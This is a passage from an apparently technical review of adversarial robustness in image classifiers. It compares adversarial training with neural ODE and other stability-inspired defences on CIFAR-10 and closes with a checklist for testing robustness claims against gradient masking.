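Adversarial training searches for a harmful perturbation of each training image and then adjusts the weights to classify the perturbed image correctly. This reduces how much the class scores can change near the training images in the directions that the attack finds, but it does not bound growth elsewhere. The product of the weight norms can even rise, as Xiao and colleagues found for adversarially trained VGG networks.

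The neural ODE of Chu and colleagues keeps 59.06% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step attack at 8/255, compared with 41.61% to 44.72% for three adversarially trained residual networks. This comparison is misleading if the neural ODE masks its gradients, because the same attack would then find adversarial examples less reliably for the neural ODE than for the residual networks. Huang and colleagues found that increasing the attack from 20 to 1,000 steps lowered the TRADES network's accuracy by about half a point and SONet's by 37 points.

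The TRADES network to which Kang and colleagues added SODEF had an accuracy of 85.48% on clean inputs and 53.69% under AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues tested this network in 2022 as a baseline for other defences, and none of the stability-inspired designs they examined did better at the same perturbation limit. These figures are several years old, so a new design should at least beat them.

Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. With a weaker TRADES penalty, Huang and colleagues' 10-layer network reached 82.74% accuracy on clean images and 37.64% under the 20-step attack. The stronger penalty lowered clean accuracy to 76.29% and raised accuracy under attack to 45.24%. SONet and SOBlock were appealing because they seemed to avoid this trade-off.

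For adversarially trained networks, accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on robust accuracy. The TRADES network of Kang and colleagues kept 59.42% accuracy under AutoAttack at a Euclidean norm of 0.5. The largest convex potential network of Meunier and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 33.0% at about 0.42, which no attack within that radius can reduce.

### Checks for a robustness claim

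RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, excludes networks with zero gradients, networks with random outputs and networks that run an optimisation for each prediction. Standard attacks can be unreliable for all of these. A claim about a stability-inspired network needs tests that account for its solver and any correction procedure:

- The attacker should know the whole network, including the solver. If gradients through the solver are unreliable, one should also compute perturbations on a fixed-step copy or on the network without the stabilising part, and count an image as correctly classified only if every attack fails.
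- More attack steps, random restarts and different loss functions should make little further difference by the end of the test.
- Gradient-free attacks should do less damage than gradient-based ones. They should also have enough queries to fool an undefended network at the same perturbation size.
- Accuracy should fall to chance when the perturbation is large enough to erase the image.
- If the network uses randomness, the attack should average its gradients over many runs.
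- The comparison should include the same network without the stabilising part and an adversarially trained network of similar size, with clean accuracy and computing time for each.
- If a theorem supports the claim, the tested network should satisfy its assumptions, including the sign of any damping term and the step size of the solver. Any constant in the theorem should have a numerical value.
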